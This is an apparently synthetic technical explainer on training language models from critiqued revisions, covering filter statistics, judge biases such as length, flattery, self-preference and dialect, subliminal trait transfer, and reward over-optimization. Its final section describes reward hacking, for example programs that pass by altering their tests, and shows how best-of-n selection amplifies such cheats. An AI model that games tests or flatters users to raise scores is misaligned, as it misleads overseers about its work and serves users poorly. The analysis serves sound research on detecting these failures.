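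### A minimum score, a minimum gain, or both

The pseudocode requires both a minimum score and a minimum gain. A minimum score of 1.0 alone would let through a revision that rose from 0.98 to 1.01, which is probably noise, and a minimum gain alone would let through one that turned a terrible answer into a poor one. Using the gain also avoids comparing a reward model's scores across prompts.

Re-ReST's check returns pass or fail, so every accepted revision has replaced a failure with a success, and the method doesn't need a separate rule that the score must rise. R2-Write keeps a revision whenever its score rises and stops revising when the score reaches a target, which is 8 out of 10 for general quality. In the published pseudocode, a text that never reaches the target still enters the training set. The pseudocode also restores the old score and feedback after a failed revision but not the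 old text, so implementations should restore all three.

**Illustration 1: how many bad revisions get through.** Suppose the policy writes 200 revisions and 40% of them are better than the first attempt. The filter accepts 80% of the better ones and 30% of the rest.

| | Better | No better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Accepted | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The filter sounds respectable, yet 36 of the 100 revisions it keeps are no better than what they replace. In general, if a share $b$ of revisions are better, and the filter accepts a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, the share of the accepted set that is no better is

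$$\frac{(1-b)f}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

If the filter wrongly accepted 15% instead of 30%, this share would fall from 36% to 22%. If the filter still wrongly accepted 30% but better critiques raised $b$ from 40% to 70%, the share would fall to 14%. Improving the critic can therefore lower this share more than improving the filter does.

**Illustration 2: a gain that isn't there.** The loop revises outputs because they scored badly, and some of them scored badly by bad luck. Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any unusual score:

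$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = -2] = -1$$

Now the policy rewrites the output in different words without making it better or worse, and the scorer makes a fresh error. The expected new score is −1, so the rewrite seems to have gained a full point. This is regression to the mean. About two-thirds of such rewrites would pass a minimum gain of 0.5, but only about 5% would also reach a minimum score of 1.0, so it makes sense to require both.

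The false gain is smaller if the rewrite keeps whatever misled the scorer the first time, such as an unusual format. Developers can avoid most of it by having a second evaluator score both versions. Because the second evaluator was not used to choose which outputs to revise, its errors should not favour the revision, as long as they are independent of the first evaluator's errors.

### Why training leaves out the critique

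The training example omits the first attempt and the critique because users will send only a prompt and expect a good answer straight away.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the critique in the training exchanges. They used ordinary reinforcement learning on two-turn exchanges and rewarded both the first answer and the revision. The policy learned to use critiques, so its revisions improved, but its first answers, written without a critique, hardly improved.

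*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the general idea to Snell and colleagues (2022), who sampled outputs from a model given extra context and trained the same model to produce them without it. The revision has to make sense without that context. A policy trained on revisions beginning "You're right, I got the freezing point wrong" would start apologising to users for mistakes it hadn't made. Huang and colleagues therefore tell the policy to write only the answer, with no introduction or closing notes.

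Leaving out the critique creates a mismatch. The policy wrote the revision $y_1$ with probability $\pi(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)$, where $y_0$ is the first attempt and $c$ the critique, but training raises $\pi(y_1 \mid x)$. In theory, developers can correct for this by multiplying each revision's reward by an importance weight:

$$W = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(y_{1,t} \mid x, y_{1,<t})}{\pi(y_{1,t} \mid x, y_0, c, y_{1,<t})}$$

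The weighted average reward of the revisions equals the policy's average reward when it sees only the prompt, as long as every answer it could give to the prompt is also a possible revision. But the weight is a product over all the tokens, so if removing the critique makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% less probable, $W$ is about 0.000035. A few revisions with unusually large weights then account for most of the update, and training becomes unstable.

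Song and colleagues compared training with full importance weights, weights limited to a narrow range, and no weights. Training without weights was the most stable and gave the best final results, so the bias from omitting them did less harm than the noise from including them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also omits the weights, and they show that it is a special case of their method in which the reward is 1 or 0. It did worse than their versions that measure each reward against a baseline, because failed revisions contribute nothing to its training.

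Ignoring the mismatch is harmful when the critique contains information the policy lacks. In the salt example, the critique contained a question about when salt stops working, and the policy produced the figure of −21 °C itself. If the figure had come from the critique, the training example would have rewarded the policy for stating a figure it might not have learned. Many such examples could teach it to make up plausible figures.

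The revisions also contain few of the policy's own mistakes. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the general problem: a model trained on text from another distribution has to continue its own text when people use it. If it makes an error, it has seen few examples of what to do next. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* instead uses a copy of the model that sees the feedback to correct the policy's own outputs. This did substantially better than training on the copy's outputs.

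In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the policy keeps the start of its attempt and uses the critique to rewrite only what follows a chosen error, so part of the training text still comes from its original attempt. The rewritten part has the same mismatch, and the paper calls the resulting update "a surrogate rather than an unbiased gradient".

### Turning the critique into the model's own thoughts

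In R2-Write, Liu and colleagues put the missing critique into the private reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. After the judge comments on a draft, the writer model restates the comments as its own doubts, in phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", then plans a fix and rewrites the draft. The training example contains the initial reasoning, the first draft and these reflections, followed by the final text. The trained model should therefore learn to criticise its own drafts when no judge is available.

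The judge scored each text against rubrics. The 3,000 training prompts were those on which a model's answer fell furthest below a reference answer. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored as follows on WritingBench, a benchmark that another model grades out of 100:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Final texts from R2-Write, without reasoning | 76.70 |
| Reasoning and answers from a larger model | 78.82 |
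| R2-Write's reasoning, reflections and final texts | 80.71 |

The row without reasoning is closest to the five-step pipeline, which keeps only the final output. The model in that row scored almost five points higher than the untrained model. Training on the full examples added another four points, but the reflections probably account for less than that, because the comparison removes all the reasoning, not just the reflections. R2-Write beat the larger model's examples, which also include reasoning, by only 1.9 points, and some of that margin may come from R2-Write's revised final texts.

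A model can also learn to write reflections that do not improve the final text. In a later reinforcement-learning stage, Liu and colleagues rewarded a reflection only if it found a real problem, proposed a suitable fix and changed the final text accordingly. Compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded the final text alone, this raised the score from 82.22 to 83.80 and made the reasoning about 20% shorter.

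### Revisions inside reinforcement learning

Revisions can also be used directly in reinforcement learning, where they are most useful on prompts that the policy always fails. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, but adding one successful revision to the group provides a signal.

Good revisions can cause the opposite problem. If 95% of revisions succeed and the algorithm compares each one with the average of eight, all eight will be correct for about two-thirds of prompts. The policy learns nothing from those prompts because no revision differs from the average. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, which builds the idea of a minimum gain into the training signal. A correct revision then has a positive weight until the policy's first attempts are all correct.

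**Critique-GRPO.** Zhang and colleagues add a few revisions to the group of first attempts, with correct ones taking priority, and train on them without the critique. They compared this with fine-tuning on filtered outputs. The scores are averages over eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.04 | 53.23 |
| Fine-tuning on correct first attempts | 34.27 | 54.84 |
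| Fine-tuning on correct revisions | 35.21 | 59.45 |
| Fine-tuning on both | 35.66 | 55.84 |
| Reinforcement learning on first attempts | 42.66 | 64.46 |
| Critique-GRPO | 47.08 | 68.26 |

Revisions made better fine-tuning data than first attempts for both models, though the gain was less than a point for the older one. Adding correct first attempts to the revisions hurt Qwen3-8B, perhaps because those attempts came mostly from easy problems. This result is somewhat at odds with the argument for including them, so developers have reason to test training sets with and without them. Reinforcement learning without any revisions beat every kind of fine-tuning.

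Most of Critique-GRPO's gain came from giving more weight to tokens in the revisions that the policy had assigned low probability. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding one random revision raised the score from 42.66 to 43.26, choosing better revisions raised it to 43.95, and the extra weighting raised it to 47.08. Low-probability tokens contain what the policy hasn't yet learned, so emphasising them makes sense when a mechanical check has confirmed the answer. With a weak judge, the emphasis could reinforce the judge's mistakes.

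**Reagent.** *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to agents that search the web, run code and read files. The judge writes a critique of the whole trajectory and scores it from 0 to 1, without seeing the correct answer. The agent revises each attempt once. Each attempt's reward is the result of an answer check plus 0.3 times the judge's score. The algorithm compares first attempts and revisions in one group.

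GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. On its text-only questions, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 34.0% when trained without the judge, 36.9% with the judge's scores, and 43.7% with the scores and the critique-guided revisions. The agent received no critiques at test time.

The agents answered 35, 38 and 45 of these questions correctly, but there are only 103 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference. The results on other benchmarks make a real effect more likely. Adding revisions to the judge's scores gave a higher result on ten of the twelve benchmarks, the same result on one and a slightly lower result on one. Many of these gains were small, such as the rise from 45.3% to 46.2% on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites.

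The version with revisions also used twice as many training trajectories per question. Fan and colleagues did not test twice as many first attempts, or revisions without critiques, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques.

Reagent keeps the critique in the prompt when it trains on a revision. This avoids the mismatch, but Song and colleagues found that similar training barely improved first answers. It may have worked better in Reagent because first attempts and revisions share a group. A mediocre first attempt scores lower relative to a good revision, so training pushes the policy away from it more strongly. Neither paper tests this explanation.

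GOLF, a method from Huang and colleagues, puts all the failed attempts at a prompt and their critiques into a single request for revisions. If every first attempt has failed, GOLF replaces one of them with a successful revision. The policy trains on that revision without the critiques in the prompt, and a modified importance weight limits the influence of any one token. The policy also trains on a separate group of revisions, with the critiques still in the prompt, to get better at revising.

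On chat and creative writing, Huang and colleagues compared GOLF with Critique-GRPO, using a judge with 235 billion parameters for the rewards and critiques:

| Policy | Before training | Critique-GRPO | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.30 | 40.92 | 50.19 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 53.95 | 66.96 | 69.26 |

Nearly half of GOLF's 9.27-point lead over Critique-GRPO on Llama comes from one of the six columns in the average. That column is AlpacaEval's win rate adjusted for answer length, on which GOLF scored 69.67 and Critique-GRPO 43.31. The average also includes AlpacaEval's ordinary win rate, so it counts the same benchmark twice. Without the length-adjusted column, the lead is 5.9 points. On Qwen, it was only 2.3 points with all six columns included.

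Model judges graded all these benchmarks. The training reward came from comparisons with reference answers written by GPT-4o, which also graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect a closer match to GPT-4o's preferences.

The maths results avoid this problem because a program checks the answers. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen-3-8B scored 55.1% with GRPO, 55.5% with Critique-GRPO and 58.5% with GOLF. But the "critique" for maths was just the correct answer with an instruction not to work backwards from it, so developers can't use that version on problems whose answers they don't know.

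Huang and colleagues also compared ways of using the revisions, measuring the results on the chat and writing benchmarks. Adding revisions only when the first attempts were failing gave an average score about 27% higher than adding them to every group. Mixing them into reinforcement learning gave an average score about 37% higher than fine-tuning on the same revisions. On programming problems, GOLF scored 47.7%, about the same as the 47.5% for the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which corrects the policy's own outputs. Training on both revisions and the policy's own first attempts can therefore match that approach.

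## How the filter passes on the biases of its judges

A reward model with a slight preference for bold text will accept more answers that use it, and a policy trained on those answers will use bold more often. Reading the training set may not reveal the bias, because every answer in it can be good and the bias is visible only in the proportion of answers that use bold.

### How selection multiplies a trait

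Suppose half of a policy's answers open with a compliment to the user, and the compliments have nothing to do with quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds 0.5 for a compliment:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{trait}$$

Here the trait is 1 if the answer opens with a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. The filter keeps the top 10% of answers, which puts the cut-off at about 1.57. Answers with a compliment pass if their quality is at least 1.07, and 14.2% of them do. Those without one must reach 1.57, and only 5.8% do, so 71% of the accepted answers open with a compliment.

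If the trained policy reproduces that share, a second round of selection raises it to 86% and a third to 94%. In general, selection multiplies the odds of the trait by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the trait's share before and after selection, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the acceptance rates with and without the trait. A stricter filter makes the ratio $a_1/a_0$ larger. Keeping the top half of the answers gives a $p'$ of 60%, while keeping the top 1% gives 80%.

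The bias lowers the average quality of the accepted answers only slightly, from 1.75 with an unbiased filter to 1.70, so a developer who measured only quality would think the filter was working well.

A trait's growth over several rounds depends on selecting for it each time, since imitation alone doesn't seem to make it compound. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied lineages in which each model learns from the previous one's text. Seven traits faded or held steady over the generations, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

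### How revision adds to the trait

The next case adds revision and uses the acceptance rule from the salt example, which requires a score of at least 1.0 and, for revisions, a gain of at least 0.5. Of 1,000 first attempts, 154 with compliments and 79 without reach the minimum score, so 66% of the accepted first attempts contain compliments.

The judge shares the reward model's preference for compliments. When a rejected answer has no compliment, the judge generates a critique recommending a warmer opening, and the policy only adds a compliment. All 421 of these revisions gain exactly 0.5, and 75 of them also reach the minimum score. The share of accepted answers with compliments rises to 74%, and the 75 added answers are all worse than the answers that passed without a compliment. An unbiased re-scorer would have recorded zero gain for every revision and rejected them all.

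A second evaluator helps only if its biases differ from the first one's. If developers average the biased score with an unbiased one that measures quality equally well, the bonus for a compliment falls to 0.25 and the share after one round of top-10% selection falls from 71% to 61%. If both evaluators have the same bias, averaging changes nothing. Tayal and colleagues describe a similar limit in debates between models, where participants with shared biases reach "redundant consensus".

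### Length, formatting and flattery

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example of two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other runs to several paragraphs with bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer slightly higher.

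Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which traits raise scores by themselves in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They changed one trait at a time, as He and colleagues did to test explanations. A language model rewrote answers to add the trait, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. The researchers tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the preferences of four reward models and three general-purpose judges.

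The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Averaged across the five traits, the correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

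A strong preference is not always a bias, though. The evaluators chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose them too, and the reward models' choices differed from the majority's on only about 15% of those pairs.

Some of these preferences probably come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of the data used to train the four reward models, when only one of two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

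In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with about 71,600 comparisons, from which they had removed the formatting under test, and added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other didn't. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the answer with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs with bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

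Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on the evaluators' choices. Llama-3-8B wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The policy already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more of both after training with any of the four reward models. One of these reward models was trained without deliberately biased data, so cleaning the comparisons was not enough to prevent the increase.

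Shinoda and colleagues found the same for length, using a similar procedure with about 60,000 prompts, two policies and three reward models. After training, Llama-3-8B's answers were 11% to 20% longer and Gemma-2-9B's were 18% to 28% longer. Neither study used rejection-sampling fine-tuning. DPO also pushes the policy away from the rejected answers, so training only on the accepted ones might have a smaller effect.

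### What correcting the score achieves

The simplest remedy for a length preference is to subtract a small amount from the score for each character. Shinoda and colleagues compared this penalty with two other corrections that don't require retraining the reward model. One uses regression to estimate the part of each score that length alone explains, then subtracts it. The other finds the neurons whose activity most closely tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the question, and holds their activity at typical values.

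The table shows the results for the reward model FsfairX. The accuracy columns show how often it preferred the better answer on the benchmark RewardBench. The other columns describe Llama-3-8B after training on FsfairX's choices, with win rates from AlpacaEval. Before this training, Llama-3-8B had an adjusted win rate of 26.1% and an ordinary win rate of 32.1%.

| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Change in the policy's answer length | Win rate adjusted for length | Ordinary win rate |
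|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | +20% | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | −4% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Regression on length | 93.5% | 86.0% | −2% | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| Fixed neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | +19% | 39.5% | 51.2% |

The penalty and the regression both stopped the answers from getting longer and raised the adjusted win rate by more than five points. The ordinary win rate fell, but that isn't clear evidence of worse answers. The AlpacaEval judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which preferred answers with bold text to otherwise identical ones 89.5% of the time in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

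Fixing the neurons avoided the trade-off between the two win rates and somewhat improved the trained policy, but it did not remove the length preference. The length of the policy's answers hardly changed, and neither did the reward model's accuracy when the better answer was shorter.

A correction can also go too far. On the benchmark RM-Bench, regression raised the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better answer had plainer formatting, but cut it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer had richer formatting. With a different reward model, training with the length penalty made the policy's answers 20% shorter and slightly lowered its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Developers should therefore set the strength of a correction using pairs where the better answer is plainer as well as pairs where it is more elaborate.

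Retraining the reward model is a more thorough remedy. Bharadwaj and colleagues, much like He and colleagues, retrained it with extra comparisons in which only the rejected answer had the trait. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while overall RewardBench scores stayed about the same. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

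For lists and flattery, the reward models' disagreement with people rose by about four points after training against those traits. The models had rewarded lists about as much as people valued them, and flattery somewhat less, so the training overcorrected. Developers should first measure how much people value a trait and correct only the excess. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the retrained reward models, so their results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a policy.

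### When the order of the answers matters

The effect of position bias, which Pan and colleagues list among the known faults of AI feedback, depends on how the answers are ordered. If the order is random, a preference for the second answer adds noise to the verdicts but doesn't favour any trait. The bias does more harm when the pipeline always shows the revision after the first attempt, because it then favours revisions.

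Suppose a judge picks the second of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the revision is always shown second, 60% of revisions that improve nothing would count as improvements. Randomizing the order would lower this to 50%, and requiring the revision to win in both orders would lower it to 24%, if the two verdicts are independent. Swapping the order doesn't correct a bias toward longer or more flattering answers, because an answer is just as long and flattering in either position.

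### Judges that favour related models

Judges also tend to prefer their own text and that of models trained on it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the students against each other.

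The leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than another judge does. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges, each measured on its own student.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, because they rated the students similarly. That may mean that neither was biased, or that they had the same preferences. Using a second judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent rating.

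The bias seems to work mainly through style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained on the answers identified which of the three students had written them 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini models from 17.5% to 9.0%.

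These students learned from text that the larger models had written. In a version closer to the pipeline described here, the larger models only chose between pairs of sampled answers, and the students learned from those choices through DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. Selection by a judge can evidently make a policy more appealing to that judge in particular, but much less than imitating the judge's text does.

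Self-preference therefore matters most when a filter chooses between outputs from several models, including models related to the judge. It also matters when the judge writes some of the revisions. Even if a single policy generates all the outputs, the judge can still favour those closest to its own style.

Using a more distantly related judge reduces the bias. The leakage score was 8.9% when the judges came from the same series as the models that wrote the training text, and 2.8% when they came from an older series in the same family. Developers who have no suitable alternative can calibrate the judge. Li and colleagues tested a GPT-4 judge on human-labelled pairs of answers, in which one answer came from a model trained on text from GPT-4 or a related model. The judge's mistakes favoured the model trained on that text more often than the other one, by 17.8 points. Asking the judge to reason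 first lowered the difference to 15.6 points, and calibrating its scores on separate examples lowered it to 7.3. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help on these pairs (18.7 points), so removing style is not a dependable fix.

### Dialect

A filter can also favour one dialect over another. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated the prompts and answers in 1,843 benchmark examples from mainstream American English into this dialect, using rules that its speakers had checked.

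On average, the reward models were four percentage points less accurate on the translated examples, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. In the mainstream English version, the reward model preferred a refusal, but in the translated version it preferred the answer that gave the PIN.

All 17 models scored answers lower when they were translated into African American Language. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, the models gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English. A filter that used these models would remove most of the dialect from the training set, even on prompts from people who speak it.

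The translation method may have exaggerated the effect. Raters gave sentences produced by some of its rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised awkward text as well as dialect. On 2,365 pairs that used text from real speakers, six reward models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, unlike a reward model's usual input.

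Mire and colleagues did not train any policies or test any remedies. Adding comparisons written by speakers of African American Language could improve accuracy, but it wouldn't settle which dialect a model should reply in. Mire and colleagues argue that speakers should have a say in that decision, and they cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

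### Values inherited from the base model

Because reward models start as language models, they already have some preferences before they are trained on human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom. The pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave those words, before any preference training.

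To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's training method preserves more of the base model.

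Christian and colleagues studied the evaluators but did not train any policies on their scores. They expect such policies to acquire the same preferences, which is plausible. One-word answers are also very different from what a filter normally scores, although earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens.

These results are another reason to build the reward model and the judge on different base models. Two evaluators built on the same base model can share these preferences even if they were trained on entirely different comparisons.

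### Traits that pass through a content filter

Research on subliminal learning suggests that reading the accepted outputs and removing those that show an unwanted trait doesn't always protect against these biases. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the remaining sequences. The copy became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

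van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the effect. They also trained a classifier to distinguish sequences written by a panda-loving model from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a simple statistical filter would have missed the trait.

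The effect is uneven. Training on numbers from a model told to love Donald Trump raised the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned Trump from about 0.06% to 78%, but a few animals became less popular after training on numbers from a model told to love them. Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The replication also used LoRA, so it doesn't show whether the effect depends on it.

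Ordinary prose can also pass traits from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a hidden preference for dolphins paraphrased text, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

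In all these experiments, the biased model wrote the training text, whereas the judge in a filter only selects from text the policy wrote. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this case. An ordinary Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a second copy, told to love an animal, picked its favourite and least favourite. The researchers then fine-tuned one model on the favourites and another on the least favourites. The model trained on the favourites gave the animal a higher probability on 70% of the test questions for cats, 96% for lions and 84% for pandas.

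A second round of fine-tuning increased the difference between the two models by about 40% to 65%, as expected from the trait calculation. With DPO, the difference was much larger for cats and lions after the first round, but shrank in the second.

The design makes it easier for the bias to transfer than it would be in practice. Magistrali and colleagues scored each sequence by how much more probable it became when the judge was told to love the animal, so the selection depended only on the bias. Judges that gave verdicts in words had weaker and less consistent effects. When the bias came only from the judge's instructions, the results mostly went in the wrong direction.

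Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's whole score instead. They used GRPO to train models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to write lists of invented words or numbers. The reward was the log-probability that a judge with a favourite animal gave to each list. They compared runs whose judges had different favourites, and 17 of the 48 combinations of model, task and animals showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

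The shifts were small. They typically changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animals that the models actually named hardly changed. The judges' preferences affected superficial features of the text. For example, the judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges from another model family favoured different strings, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from these judges.

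This supports choosing a judge from a different family than the policy, but the protection is incomplete. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 pairs from an existing set of 740,000 human and AI preferences. The selection favoured pairs in which instructing a model to behave in a certain way, such as flattering the user, would raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Although no text was added and no labels were changed, training on the selected pairs passed on the trait, even to models from other families.

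Reading the outputs still catches false claims and obvious flattery. For traits that readers can't see, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. In a pipeline like this one, the record should include the reward model and the judge as well as the policy, because either can shape the training set without writing any of it.

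## Trajectories that score well without doing the task

A filter that favours bold text still accepts mostly good answers. A filter does more harm when it gives a high score to an output that fails at the task, such as a proof with a gap the judge overlooks or a program that passes its tests because it changed them. These failures can be so rare that a developer who reads a hundred random samples finds none. Keeping only the highest-scoring outputs makes them more common among the selected outputs, because some outputs score highly through the scorer's mistakes. Researchers call it over-optimization when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

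### Why harder selection finds a scorer's errors

If the scores have only ordinary noise, the highest-scoring of n samples still gets better as n grows. In the earlier regression-to-the-mean example, half of a high score is real quality, so quality rises half as fast as the score.

Now add to that example one cheat in every 1,000 outputs, with a quality of −3, and suppose that the scorer ranks it above every honest output. Best-of-n then picks a cheat whenever the samples include one, which has probability $1 - 0.999^n$:

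| n | Chance of selecting a cheat | Average quality of the selected output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.18 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.37 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −1.05 |

Quality peaks at about n = 60, and by n = 1,000 the selected output is worse than a random one, even though the average score rises at every step. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

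A minimum score has the same weakness. If 0.1% of all outputs are cheats and the minimum accepts every cheat and 10% of honest outputs, about 1% of the accepted outputs are cheats. If it accepts only 1% of honest outputs, that share rises to about 9%.

### What the scaling experiments found

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They then selected outputs with the proxies and measured the gold score. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

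$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved the policy less than best-of-n had, and had also over-optimized it less. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

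DPO can also over-optimize, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the over-optimization curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias doesn't protect against the others.

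Neither study gave a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They treat the true quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

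Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a prompt. Best-of-16 moves the policy by at most 1.84 nats, which caps the gain at 1.92 standard deviations. A perfect scorer would gain 1.77. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the bound, and only collecting more comparisons can.

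Adding more of those comparisons improves results slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. The highest gain for each reward model grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. The formula closely fitted the results for the smallest reward model ($R^2$ = 0.992), but plain $\log M$ fitted them almost as well (0.990), so the experiment is better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues only reweighted or selected existing samples and never trained a policy, so their results are more relevant to filtering than to reinforcement learning. However, a gold model can miss problems that people would notice.

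### Stopping at the peak

If quality has a single peak, developers can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues describe HedgeTune, an algorithm that takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and finds the n with the highest expected true score. They also apply it to two gentler forms of selection. In one, higher-scoring outputs are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be, and in the other, n is random.

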